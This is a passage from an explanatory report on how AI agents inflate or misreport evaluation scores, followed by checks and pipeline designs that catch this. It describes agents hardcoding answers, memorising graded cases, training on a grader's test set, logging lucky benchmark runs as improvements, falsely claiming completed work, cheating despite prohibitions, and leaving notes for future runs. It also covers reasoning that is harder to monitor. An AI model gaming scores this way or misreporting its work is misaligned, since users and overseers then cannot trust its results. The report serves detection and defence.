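An agent can also report a correct score on examples that cover very little of the job. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or repairs software. The coding agent received written requirements and two example cases. It could submit versions of its work for scoring on these examples, and the researchers then tested the finished product on six unseen cases.

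The gap is defined as *F*(development) − *F*(held-out), where *F* estimates how well the product meets the requirements on a scale from 0 to 100. Both scores come from the benchmark, so this gap differs from the one between an agent's reported score and an independent measurement. It shows how far an agent would mislead its user by reporting the development score.

Of the 50 runs that built a product from scratch, 11 ended development with a score of at least 90. These 11 averaged 9.9 on the new cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so they did no better than the other 39.

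One of the eleven products had the answers to its two examples written into the code. But overfitting explains only part of the gap. The new cases deliberately tested requirements that the examples left out, and many products didn't run properly. Of 270 held-out tests that the researchers traced, 157 produced no valid result, mostly because the product crashed or ran out of time.

Another part of the benchmark gives a fairer comparison because its development and held-out cases came from the same pool. The coding agents started with a working product and tried to improve its score on an existing benchmark. Across 25 runs, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones.

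Wang and colleagues found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. On PinchBench, one of the five benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's product searched each task for keywords and followed instructions written for the kinds of task the model had seen. The product gained 59.4 points in development but lost 15.1 on new cases.

The examples were still useful. In a small follow-up with three runs per setting, the PDF translator scored 0 on new cases when the coding agent had no examples and 34.3 when it had two. Two further examples made no difference. A repeat that gave the product two and a half times as long for each case didn't close the gap between the last development score, which averaged 70.3, and the held-out score, which averaged 31.5.

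Wang and colleagues also checked the agents' final reports against the records of their work. Nine of 61 reports made claims that the records contradicted, and all nine said the job was complete rather than admitting partial failure. Most agents therefore described their work consistently with the evidence they had, but a high development score was poor evidence that the product would work.

### How often agents report a training score

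None of these studies isolates the phone company's mistake, in which an agent sets no data aside and reports its training score as accuracy on new cases.

| Study | What the researchers compared or checked | Faults they found |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* | The agent's validation score and its score on later years | Mostly held-out days whose labels overlap with training days |
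| Luo and colleagues | The test score in the paper and a known ceiling | Undisclosed samples and made-up data |
| Fei and colleagues | The code, logs, data and report of each run | Leakage, fitting to the grader and cherry-picking, counted together |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores on visible and unseen cases | Fitting to examples, missing functions and crashes |

The closest figures come from studies that gave agents a separate labeled evaluation file. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 5 of 312 runs (1.6%) trained on this file, while about 30% of AgentPressureBench runs used the public labels as a shortcut. Neither figure covers agents that never set any data aside.

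In the Everesteer runs, agents had to make their own split. In 162 of the 184 usable runs, the agent reported a score on data it had held out, so at most 22 runs, or 12%, reported only a training score. The true number may be zero, since those 22 runs may have reported no score at all. The agents were recent Claude models working on a financial task, where time-based validation is standard practice. The rate could be quite different for an agent with a small customer table and a target of 95%.

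Researchers could directly measure how often agents score models on their own training data by giving agents a single labelled table with no instructions about validation, recording the accuracy each agent reports, and rescoring the same model on hidden rows. They would also have to read the code, because a gap of 22 points between the two scores could come from a training score, a leaky split or a number the agent made up.

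## Telling an honest mistake from gaming the score

When an agent reports a score 22 points above an independent measurement, you can usually tell from the code how it got that score, but rarely why it worked that way. The phone company's agent may have overlooked that it was scoring the model on its training rows, or it may have known and reported "target exceeded" anyway. Anyone who plans to use the agent again needs to know which, because a reminder may be enough to fix a mistake, while an agent that pursues the score by any means may find another shortcut.

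### Four explanations for the same 100%

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice which rows it scored. | Its reasoning never mentions the choice of rows. After a reminder, it splits the table and reports 78%. | It may have noticed without writing it down. |
| It noticed but didn't see why it mattered. | Its report says openly that the 100% comes from the rows used for fitting, and still presents it as accuracy on new customers. | The explanation may be an excuse. |
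| It knew the score was too high and left that out. | Its reasoning or notes call the score inflated, but its report doesn't. | It may have summarised carelessly, with no aim of misleading anyone. |
| It fitted the model to the scored answers on purpose. | The code contains answers to individual cases, or the agent went looking for the answer file. Its reasoning gives a higher score as the aim. | It may have thought the user wanted the highest score by any means. |

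"Know" and "on purpose" are shorthand here for information that the agent wrote down or acted on. Whether a language model has intentions the way a person does is a separate question.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, has examples of three of these. In one session, the model said that a training run had finished, with 100% of its target complete. When the user doubted this, the model reread the figure and found that it was the target, not the progress so far. This looks like a failure to notice, though the model also had a warning sign, because the training loss was too high for a finished run.

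In another session, the model was trying to make a program faster. It ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a fast result by chance. Its notes gave the stable median as about 7.58 microseconds and described the method as "same code, lucky measurement", but it still recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST". The notes leave little doubt that the model had enough information to tell that the code was no faster. But they also disclosed the method, so how misleading the record was depends on which part the user saw.

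In the last example, a forecasting test, the model found the grader's test set and trained its forecaster on it. Anthropic classed this as a reward hack, its term for exploiting the scoring, and excluded such runs from the results.

Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of what an agent knew, but recent models have more control over it. In tests where GPT-6 Astra was told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found its reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. These tests measured whether models can control their reasoning, not whether they tend to hide things. A sentence like "this score is inflated"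 is still strong evidence that an agent knew about the problem, but the absence of one is weaker evidence than it used to be that the agent didn't know.

### Test messages copied into a spam filter

A developer asked an AI assistant to improve a spam filter, which was a language model with a few labelled example messages in its prompt. The assistant was supposed to write new, more varied examples. Instead it copied test messages the filter had been getting wrong into the prompt, and the filter then classified many of those messages correctly.

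The developer turned this into a small experiment, giving four models the request and the test messages 20 times each. In every run, whether or not the model had copied anything, the developer then replied that some of the examples looked identical to test cases and asked for new ones.

| Model | Runs with copied test messages | Copying runs that disclosed it | Copying runs that copied again after the reply |
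|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

In one disclosure, the model named the copied test message and recommended the practice as "in-context learning", the usual term for learning from examples in a prompt. This is good evidence that the model noticed what it was doing but missed why it mattered, since a model trying to deceive the user would be very unlikely to disclose it.

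Supplying test messages again after a user has objected looks worse than doing it once. One model agreed that the user was right and promised "genuinely new" examples, then supplied the test messages again. Even this doesn't establish intent, because a model that is bad at comparing its output with a list could do the same.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had copied nothing word for word, but neither ever objected to the accusation. So if the phone company's agent apologised for scoring its training rows, it might only be agreeing with the user. It would be more informative if the agent found the faulty line when asked a neutral question, such as which rows the score came from.

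The experiment used one prompt in a plain chat, where the models couldn't run any code, and it didn't measure how much the copying raised the filter's score. The large differences between models may not carry over to other tasks.

### A Quran recitation checker

Askarbekuly and colleagues gave two coding agents the same loop and the same chance to memorise scored answers. Their service on the messaging app Telegram helps people learning to recite the Quran from memory. The agents had to write a program that reads an automatic transcript of a recording, identifies the verses, splits the transcript by verse, and rejects recordings that aren't recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for identifying, splitting and rejecting, so lower is better. The starting program rejected every recording and scored 2.0.

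The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each did three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. In Study 1, the script scored the program on the same 258 recordings the agents used to improve it. Whenever the program got a recording wrong, the failure report also printed the correct verses.

| Study 1 | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.078 | 0.007 |
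| Experiments per run | 12 to 13 | 16 to 30 |
| Lines of code in the final program | 202 to 341 | 387 to 486 |
| Verse numbers written into the program | 0 | 19 to 41 |

All six runs used much the same method. They standardised the spelling, searched for short matching phrases and then aligned the transcript with the verses. By the 13th experiment Codex was only modestly ahead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude Code's 0.062 to 0.088. Claude Code then stopped, refusing to write special cases for single recordings and calling the remaining errors "structurally unwinnable". Codex carried on and wrote special cases for many of its remaining errors. One of its programs linked a single garbled transcript directly to the right verse. Two of its programs finished with scores of 0.005 and 0.006. The dataset's own answers would have scored worse, at 0.008, because two of them were inconsistent.

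A simple script counted the verse numbers by searching the finished programs for six-digit strings, the format of a verse number. The counts are easy to repeat because no one had to judge the agent's motives. They may include some legitimate constants, such as the verse where a chapter begins, so none of these programs could have memorised more than 41 distinct verses.

### Memorising when no rule forbids it

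The instructions did not forbid memorising answers. They rewarded a better score and used simplicity only to break ties. The failure report included the answers, and there was no held-out set. On a literal reading, Codex followed its instructions, while Claude Code accepted a worse score for a kind of simplicity that nobody had requested.

But the purpose of the program was clear. A rule that recognises one garbled recording doesn't help the next person who recites, and Claude Code inferred this from the same instructions. Askarbekuly and colleagues accept that Codex broke no rule, but they call the result specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

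An agent can deliberately fit a model to the scored answers and still be honest about it. Codex gamed the score by raising it with a shortcut that couldn't improve the program on new recordings. But it didn't disobey anyone, and nothing in the study suggests that it hid what it had done. Anyone could read the memorised verses in the program, and the agents saved a version of their code for every experiment.

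A ban might have been enough to prevent this, as it nearly was in AgentPressureBench, but Askarbekuly and colleagues didn't test one.

### What changed in the second study

For Study 2 the researchers changed four things at once:

- They set aside 107 of the recordings as a held-out set and let the agents work on the other 151.
- They removed the correct verses from the failure reports.
- They told both agents that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers would not transfer to it.
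- They isolated each run, so that an agent could not see other runs' files or history.

The researchers isolated the runs because one Codex run had used the shared version history to read earlier logs and a Claude run's unfinished program, and Claude Code had twice saved notes addressed to "future runs". No instruction forbade either. They discarded the affected Study 2 attempts and repeated them.

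None of the new programs contained verse numbers. The last column of the table leaves out the error for rejecting recordings that aren't recitation.

| Run | Score on the agent's 151 recordings | Score on the 107 held-out recordings | Held-out score without rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
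| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Before the study, the researchers predicted that Codex's scores would get much worse on held-out recordings than Claude Code's. On average, Codex's scores worsened by 0.231 and Claude Code's by 0.052, but nearly all of the difference comes from one recording. The held-out set contained only two recordings that weren't recitation, and the second Codex program wrongly accepted one of them, which added a rejection error of 0.5 to its score. Without the rejection error, the averages are 0.064 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code.

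Codex did better than Claude Code at identifying and dividing verses in the held-out recordings, averaging 0.085 against 0.121 (lower is better). The researchers had expected the opposite. Codex had gamed the score in Study 1 but was also good at building a general method, so evidence of gaming doesn't show that the underlying model is poor. Codex's lead is uncertain, though, because the best Claude Code run beat two of the three Codex runs.

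With three runs per agent, even complete separation between two groups would happen one time in 20 if there were no real difference. The counts of verse numbers are better evidence than the averages, because all three Codex runs memorised answers in Study 1 and none did in Study 2.

It is unclear why the memorising stopped. The paper's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure", but its discussion says that the design can't separate the effects of the four changes. If the disclosure was enough, Codex may simply have misunderstood what the users wanted in Study 1. If the memorising stopped because the answers were removed from the failure reports, Codex may have been just as willing to memorise them as before. In two runs, Codex still pushed its score on its own recordings down to 0.008 with code that looked general, but that code did little or no better on the held-out set than the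 code from the run that stopped at 0.045.

### Apparent-success-seeking

Many cases lie between an innocent mistake and deliberate gaming. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes one group of them as "apparent-success-seeking". Across many kinds of task, the AI tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. It oversells its work, plays down problems and stops early while claiming to have finished.

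Greenblatt attributes the behavior to a collection of habits that make the models' work look good, rather than to a hidden plan. The essay argues that models picked up these habits because training rewarded work on hard-to-check tasks for how good it looked.

In one example close to the phone company's problem, Greenblatt had AIs build a set of questions that should each have taken several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed a neat sample and mentioned no problem. When asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw immediately. In another case, an AI merged several solutions to a task with a numerical score, and one of them was plainly cheating. The AI didn't say so clearly in its summary, but confirmed it as soon as Greenblatt asked.

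These answers suggest that the AI had the information it needed. They don't show that the information affected its first report, because the question may have prompted a new check. Greenblatt is unsure whether such silence comes from the AI's motives or a lack of ability, but thinks motives are the more likely cause when the AI did the cheating itself.

The essay is based mostly on one researcher's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, unsupervised and very hard tasks. Greenblatt expects fewer problems in ordinary programming. The problems were worst where a program couldn't easily check the work. Anyone with 200 rows that weren't used in training can check a customer model, so the essay's idea may apply less well there, unless nobody is going to run that check.

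### False reports in real coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such behaviour in 20,574 logged sessions between developers and coding agents. A language model picked out 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying tests had passed when the next message showed they hadn't.

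The cause of about 48% of these false reports was unclear from the log. When two researchers labelled the causes of 100 episodes of all kinds, they agreed only 65% of the time. Sorting reports into mistakes and deception is therefore unreliable even with the whole conversation available.

The share of episodes that involved false reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the rate of all episodes per user message fell. False reports did not necessarily become more common, since other problems may have declined faster. The rise also isn't statistically significant when agents in code editors and agents on the command line are analyzed separately. Part of it may come from a shift towards command-line agents, whose episodes involve false reports more often.

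These figures include only the problems that a developer objected to. A user who believes a reported accuracy of 100% has no reason to object, so the phone company's case would be missing from the count.

Another analysis covered 8,600 sessions, partly from the same public logs, and didn't depend on complaints. A language model judged whether the agent's messages would leave a reasonable user with a better impression than the session's evidence supported, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. It found severe overstatements, meaning ones that were blatant or had serious consequences, in about 1.8% of sessions. The judge was told to excuse claims with some real basis, such as a misread log, so the phone company's 100% probably wouldn't be labeled severe, since the script did print that number.

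### Dishonesty or incompetence

One reason to suspect incompetence is that people with nothing to hide make the same mistake, as the hundreds of published papers with leakage show. Training scores are nearly always too high, so an agent that reports one by accident will seem to be inflating its result on purpose. Better models also make fewer such errors. In the Everesteer runs, Haiku 4.5 often overstated its score badly, and Fable 5.1 never did. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, and OpenAI reports much less deceptive behaviour from GPT-6 Astra. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour described in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year.

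The case that agents are being dishonest rests on reports that left out what the agent had already found. The model that logged a lucky run as "NEW BEST" had the stable median in its notes, so better measurement skills would not have changed the entry. The direction of the errors is also stronger evidence when the agent is describing its progress, because no arithmetic effect biases such descriptions upwards. In AgentSWE, the false final reports all erred towards success. Greenblatt almost never sees an AI say unprompted that it may have done a poor job.

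Greater ability can also make gaming easier. In AgentPressureBench the better-ranked agents took more shortcuts, and Mythos Preview trained on the grader's test set, which Anthropic hadn't seen a model do in those evaluations before. Clear instructions reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that were impossible to solve, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For Opus 4.6 the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. Cheating that continues after the prompt forbids it is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

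Each position explains different failures best. If an agent doesn't notice which rows it scored, or doesn't see why that matters, it lacks a skill, and the evidence suggests that newer models are acquiring it. Whether an agent reports bad news depends more on what its training rewarded, and progress there is less even. Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims of completion, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because, when it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false. The drop in false completion claims is therefore weak evidence of how the model would report a disappointing score to a user who insisted on 95%.

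## Checks the agent can run on its own result

If the phone company's agent scored its training rows by mistake, a few simple checks could have stopped it from writing "target exceeded". An agent that games its score can skip the checks or misreport their results, so they mainly protect against mistakes. Protecting against gaming requires someone else to score the model.

### Seven steps on the 1,000 rows

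The table lists the checks in the order an agent would run them.

| Step | Result for the agent's run | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the rows behind the score | "All 1,000", the same rows the tree was fitted to | Training scores | Earlier choices based on those rows |
| 2. Confirm that fitting used none of them | 1,000 customers in both lists | Training scores, partial overlap | Copies under another customer number |
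| 3. Print training and held-out scores together | 100%, with no held-out score to print | A missing split, overfitting | Leaks that raise both scores |
| 4. Compare with a trivial baseline | 50% for always predicting the same outcome | Useless models | Training scores, most leaks |
| 5. Look for duplicates and for columns that encode the answer | Nothing, if the table is clean | Copied rows, a final-bill column | Training scores, weak leaks |
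| 6. Shuffle the labels and repeat everything | Still 100%, where chance is 50% | Training scores, choices made before the split | Duplicates, a final-bill column |
| 7. Compare with the known difficulty of the task | 100% is implausible for customers' decisions | Very large errors | Inflated scores that look reasonable |

The second step works best as code that halts the run with an error message:

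```python
shared = set(fit_ids) & set(scored_ids)
assert not shared, f"{len(shared)} scored rows also used in fitting"
```

The agent's script would have crashed here with a count of 1,000. The lists should contain customer numbers rather than row positions, which can change when the code sorts or filters the table.

The baseline in step 4 matters more when one outcome is rare. If only 5% of customers had cancelled, a model that always predicts "stays" would reach the 95% target without finding any customer who is about to leave. *PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, recommends other metrics for such data, including the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

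When the agent finds a fault, it will fix it and score the model again, which reuses the held-out rows. It should therefore run the checks on validation rows and save the test rows for the end. With 1,000 customers, it could use 600 for fitting, 200 for validation and 200 for the final test.

### Duplicates and columns that give the answer away

A program can find exact copies by comparing every column except the customer number. Near-copies are harder to find because someone has to decide how similar two rows can be before they count as copies. Korkmaz (2026) used *bioLeak*, a software package for detecting leakage in medical data, to search gene measurements from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples for near-identical pairs on opposite sides of a split. At a similarity threshold of 0.995, where 1 is the maximum, the search found 21,435 pairs even in the more careful of two designs. Many were probably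 repeat measurements, but the count depends on the threshold, so an agent should inspect some pairs before deleting anything.

The agent can look for columns that encode the answer by testing how well each one predicts the label by itself. This test would catch the final-bill column, but it can miss weaker leaks. Korkmaz added three leaky columns to the cancer data, including a noisy copy of the outcome. They raised the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, from 0.717 to 0.810, but none predicted the outcome strongly enough on its own to trigger a warning.

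A test of all the columns together flagged the leak, but in simulations the same kind of test also flagged clean data when the columns had real predictive value. Statistics alone therefore can't show whether a column is legitimate. The agent also has to check whether the company would know the column's value on the day it makes the prediction. If that isn't in the table's documentation, the agent needs to ask the user.

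### Shuffling the labels

When a score is higher than expected, Achterweust and colleagues suggest shuffling the training labels, retraining the model and checking that its score falls to chance. Shuffling breaks the link between customers and outcomes, so a model has nothing real to learn. For the phone company's agent, which had no held-out rows, the test looks like this:

```python
y_shuffled = np.random.permutation(y)
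model = DecisionTreeClassifier()
model.fit(X, y_shuffled)
print(model.score(X, y_shuffled))   # 1.00
```

If the agent shuffles the labels and scores the tree on its own training rows, the tree still gets 100%, because it memorises shuffled labels as easily as real ones. If the agent splits the table after shuffling and scores the 200 held-out rows, the result is about 50%. A single shuffle can give anywhere from 43% to 57% by chance, so an agent that sees 55% should repeat the test before it looks for a fault.

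The agent has to shuffle the labels at the start and rerun every later step. If it fits the tree to shuffled labels but scores it against the original ones, the fault stays hidden. The tree returns the shuffled labels, which match the originals about half the time, so the score is 50%. The same happens if the agent keeps its old predictions and compares them with shuffled labels. Korkmaz took this shortcut on 9,000 simulated datasets because refitting would have taken over 100 hours instead of 75 minutes. The package refits by default, and refitting one small tree takes almost no time.

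A full rerun on shuffled labels also exposes mistakes made before the split. If the agent chooses the ten best columns from the whole table, some will match the shuffled labels by luck in the held-out rows too, so the held-out score will tend to stay above 50%. If the agent normally picks the best of 100 models on the same 200 rows, repeating that search on shuffled labels could produce a winner that scores about 59%.

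But shuffling also removes some of the faults it is supposed to find. The final-bill column no longer matches the shuffled outcomes, so the score falls to 50% and the test misses the leak. Copies of the same customer usually end up with unrelated labels, so having one in the training set no longer helps the model. For medical data with several records per person, *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) instead shuffles the labels so that all of a person's records still share one. A model that only recognises people can then still score above chance. A normal result on the shuffling test therefore doesn't rule out leakage, as *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) also points out.

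Researchers also use shuffled scores to test whether a model has learned anything. On one dataset in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, 9 of 57 shuffled runs did at least as well as the real one. Counting the real run gives a *p*-value of (9 + 1)/(57 + 1), or 17%, which is weak evidence of a pattern. A leaky model can easily pass this test, so an agent shouldn't report a pass as proof that its score is sound.

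### A score that is too good for the task

The phone company's agent couldn't have calculated the 87.5% ceiling, because it didn't know each customer's true chance of cancelling. It could still have looked for earlier models of the same customers or published results on similar data. People cancel for reasons that no column records, such as moving abroad, so the agent should have investigated a perfect score. The impossible scores that Luo and colleagues found came from undisclosed samples and made-up data, so the agent should also confirm that it loaded the right file and every row in it.

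This check does little against moderate leaks. In Korkmaz's cancer example, an AUC of 0.810 would not have looked suspicious.

### Wording for the instructions and the report

A user could give the phone company's agent these instructions:

> Before any other work, choose 200 customers at random as the test rows and save their customer numbers. Do not use the test rows to fit a model, fill in missing values, choose columns or settings, or decide when to stop. Use the other 800 customers for those steps, and compare models only on rows they were not fitted to. Score the finished model on the test rows once. Never report a score on fitted rows as accuracy on new customers. If the model misses the 95% target, say so and report the score you measured.

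The final report for the tree built from 800 rows could then read:

> The model's accuracy on new customers is about 78% (156 of 200 correct, 95% interval 72% to 84%), which is below the target of 95%. These 200 customers were chosen at random before fitting, and none were used to fit or choose the model. The model was evaluated on them once. For comparison, its accuracy is 100% on the 800 customers it was fitted to, and always predicting the same outcome would give 50%.

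With this form, the original agent would have had to state that it fitted the model on all 1,000 customers it used for scoring, and it would have had no accuracy figure for new customers. The user needs the number of evaluations to judge how much selection may have inflated the score.

The instructions forbid particular actions because a specific ban seems to prevent more shortcuts than a general reminder, as it did in AgentPressureBench. This is probably because an agent can check its code line by line against "do not fit a model to these rows", whereas "avoid overfitting" leaves it to decide what counts as overfitting, and it may not include adjusting a threshold on the test labels. A specific ban also makes clear that the user prefers a true score to a high one.

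A specific ban doesn't cover mistakes its writer didn't anticipate. For example, a rule against fitting to the test rows doesn't stop an agent from randomly splitting neighbouring dates between the training and test sets, a mistake that some of the financial-data agents avoided without being told. The instructions therefore also state the general rule about what the agent may report as accuracy.

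### MLE-STAR's leakage checker

Instead of relying on the agent that built the model, developers can have another agent check its work. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe a system from Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST that enters modelling competitions. It checks every script for leakage before running it:

1. A language model reads the script and extracts the block that prepares the validation and test data.
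2. It checks that the model trains only on training rows, that it doesn't train on the validation rows before printing the final validation score, and that no information from validation or test rows influences training.
3. It answers "Yes Data Leakage" or "No Data Leakage".
4. If the answer is yes, a second prompt asks for a corrected version of the block.
5. The system puts the corrected block into the script and runs it. If the answer is no, the script runs unchanged.

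In one case, a script filled in missing values with medians from the combined training and test data. After the check, the new version calculated its statistics from the training data alone.

Nam and colleagues tested their system with the checker switched off in a Kaggle competition about passengers on a fictional spaceship. As the system refined its solution, validation accuracy rose from 81.88% to 86.77%, while test accuracy fell from 80.33% to 73.43%. The system had built features from the answer column, which the test file doesn't contain. A full rerun with shuffled labels would probably have exposed this too, because the script would have built the same features from the shuffled answers.

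This example clearly shows the damage a leak can do, but it comes from one competition and doesn't show how often the checker finds leaks or raises false alarms. The second step covers the phone company's mistake, but the repair may not, because it replaces the block that prepares the held-out data and the agent's three lines have no such block. MLE-STAR avoids that problem by telling the script-writing agent to hold out a validation set from the start.

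Luo and colleagues measured such rates for a similar checker in their leakage test. In some of their leaky projects, the training set included the test set, which is close to the phone company's error. Given the paper, logs and code, their language model caught 83% of the leaky projects and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones. Their prompt, like MLE-STAR's, listed specific things to look for. They think this matters, but they didn't compare it with a vaguer prompt.

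### An evaluation agent for AutoML pipelines

*A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) proposes an evaluation agent that reads another agent's logs, code and results without interfering. It scores each of that agent's decisions from 0 to 100 for appropriateness, consistency, completeness, efficiency and risk. A risk score below 60 marks the decision as faulty.

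The evaluation agent was tested on 125 decisions from five datasets. Of these, 75 had planted faults, such as calculating averages before splitting the data or using the answer to build a feature. The agent found 68 of the 75 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions. Its F1 score was 0.919, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct (68 of 73) with the share of faults found (68 of 75).

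In another test, the evaluation agent judged 60 short pieces of reasoning. It got 45 right (75%), versus 26.7% for a language model from the same family as the working agent. It did worst when the stated reasoning didn't match the actions taken, catching only 6 of 12 cases. A report that presents a training score as held-out accuracy would belong in this group. Only 12 of the 60 pieces were valid, so if the 75% measures only whether pieces were correctly labeled valid or invalid, a checker that called everything invalid would have scored 80%.

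These results give little indication of how well a language model would do as the checker, because Du and colleagues tested a version that used fixed rules with some random noise and no live language model. The 0.919 also came from a fairly lucky run. The average over 500 repetitions was 0.895, and only 14.4% of them did as well or better.

Faults are also likely to be rarer in real projects than in this test, where 60% of the decisions were faulty. If only 5% were faulty and the evaluation agent made errors at the same rates, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. An agent that acted on every warning would spend much of its time changing code that was already correct.

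### Shared blind spots

A checker built on the same model may miss what the first agent missed. There is good evidence that models judge their own work too kindly, but part of the problem comes from rating the work in the same conversation that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code they had just written, then compared the ratings with test results. The models rated working code higher than faulty code 99% of the time when they saw the code in a new conversation, 92% when they rated it in their next turn, and 89% when they wrote and rated it in the same response.

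*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a similar "blind spot", averaging 64.5%, in which models fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when someone else presents them. A checker should therefore start in a new session and see the code and data, but not the conversation that produced them.

Reviewing work in a new session doesn't always help much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ways of reviewing 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. The pieces were apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's reviews had an F1 score of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance.

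Adding a different model seemed to help more. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. Song also excluded one set of Claude reviews because its origin was uncertain, and the other Claude records don't include the model's raw output.

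Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is especially true of accurate models and of models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models improve, so using a better model as the checker may not make the check more independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two kinds of automated judge from different companies tended to make the same errors.

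The objection is weakest for the phone company's mistake. A few lines of code will show whether the same customer numbers appear in two lists, whichever model wrote the code. It is stronger for the final-bill column, because a checker has to know when the company sends final bills, and a second model may not know that either.

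## Checks the pipeline can enforce on the agent

Most of the checks in the last section depend on an agent running them, and an agent can hold data out correctly and still get a meaningless score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes an agent that was predicting which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, or whether they had called it a tie. The agent correctly used cross-validation to score its model. But it stored the outcomes as words and configured the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the function returned an error of zero for any predictions. The search software then treated this unremarkable model as the best candidate.

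The remedy is to let the agent compute any scores but have the stopping rule and the user rely on a score from a process the agent doesn't run. The pipeline (the harness plus the steps before and after the agent's run) can enforce this whether the agent is careless or gaming the score.

### A minimal design

1. Split the data into training, validation and test rows before the agent starts.
2. Keep the validation and test labels outside the agent's workspace, on an account or machine it can't read.
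3. Let the agent submit a model, or predictions for the held-out rows.
4. Return a single validation score, with no correct answers and no list of the rows the model got wrong.
5. Limit how many scores the agent can request, or make them coarser.
6. When the agent has finished, score the chosen model once on the test rows and send the result straight to the user.
7. Record the version of the data, the version of the code and every evaluation, including the failures.

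Having the agent submit predictions is simpler than having it submit a model, because nobody has to run the agent's code. But the agent then needs the held-out customers' descriptions to make its predictions, and the list alone doesn't prove that a working model produced it. If the agent submits a model, the scoring program can run it on rows the agent has never seen. The model should run in a container (a sealed-off environment) that doesn't hold the labels, since the submitted code could otherwise read them.

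For the fifth step, the pipeline can use a fixed budget, the Ladder or the one-bit feedback described earlier. A simple version with a budget of 20 scores could look like this:

```python
def validation_score(submission):
    if len(log) >= 20:
        raise RuntimeError("No evaluations left")
    predictions = run_in_container(submission, X_val)  # no labels inside
    score = (predictions == y_val).mean()
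    log.append((time.time(), data_version, code_version(submission), score))
    return round(score, 2)
```

This function has to run as a separate service, because an agent that could import it could also read `y_val` or delete entries from the log.

### The 1,000 rows again

The phone company's user now keeps 200 customers for validation and 200 for testing, and gives the agent the other 600. The agent can still build the same unrestricted tree, score it on its 600 rows and get 100%. But when it submits the tree, the service runs it on the validation rows and returns 77%. The stopping rule compares this score, rather than the agent's 100%, with the 95% target, so the run continues.

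Suppose the agent submits 19 more models, and the best of them, a tree with a limited number of questions, gets 83% on the validation rows. The service then scores that tree on the test rows, where it gets 162 of 200 right. The user receives a report of 81% accuracy, with a 95% interval of 76% to 86%, and a note that the agent used 20 validation scores and missed the target. The drop from 83% to 81% could come from chance or from picking the best of 20. If the agent still writes "target exceeded", the user can see from the report that the claim is wrong.

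### Hidden evaluation in AIRA2

AIRA2, a research agent built mainly at Meta, follows most of this design. Before a run, its developers randomly split the labelled data. The agents train on 80%, and the harness uses 10% to score candidates during the search and another 10% to choose the final model. The agents never see the labels in either 10% set. A separate container scores each candidate, and the agents see only the score.

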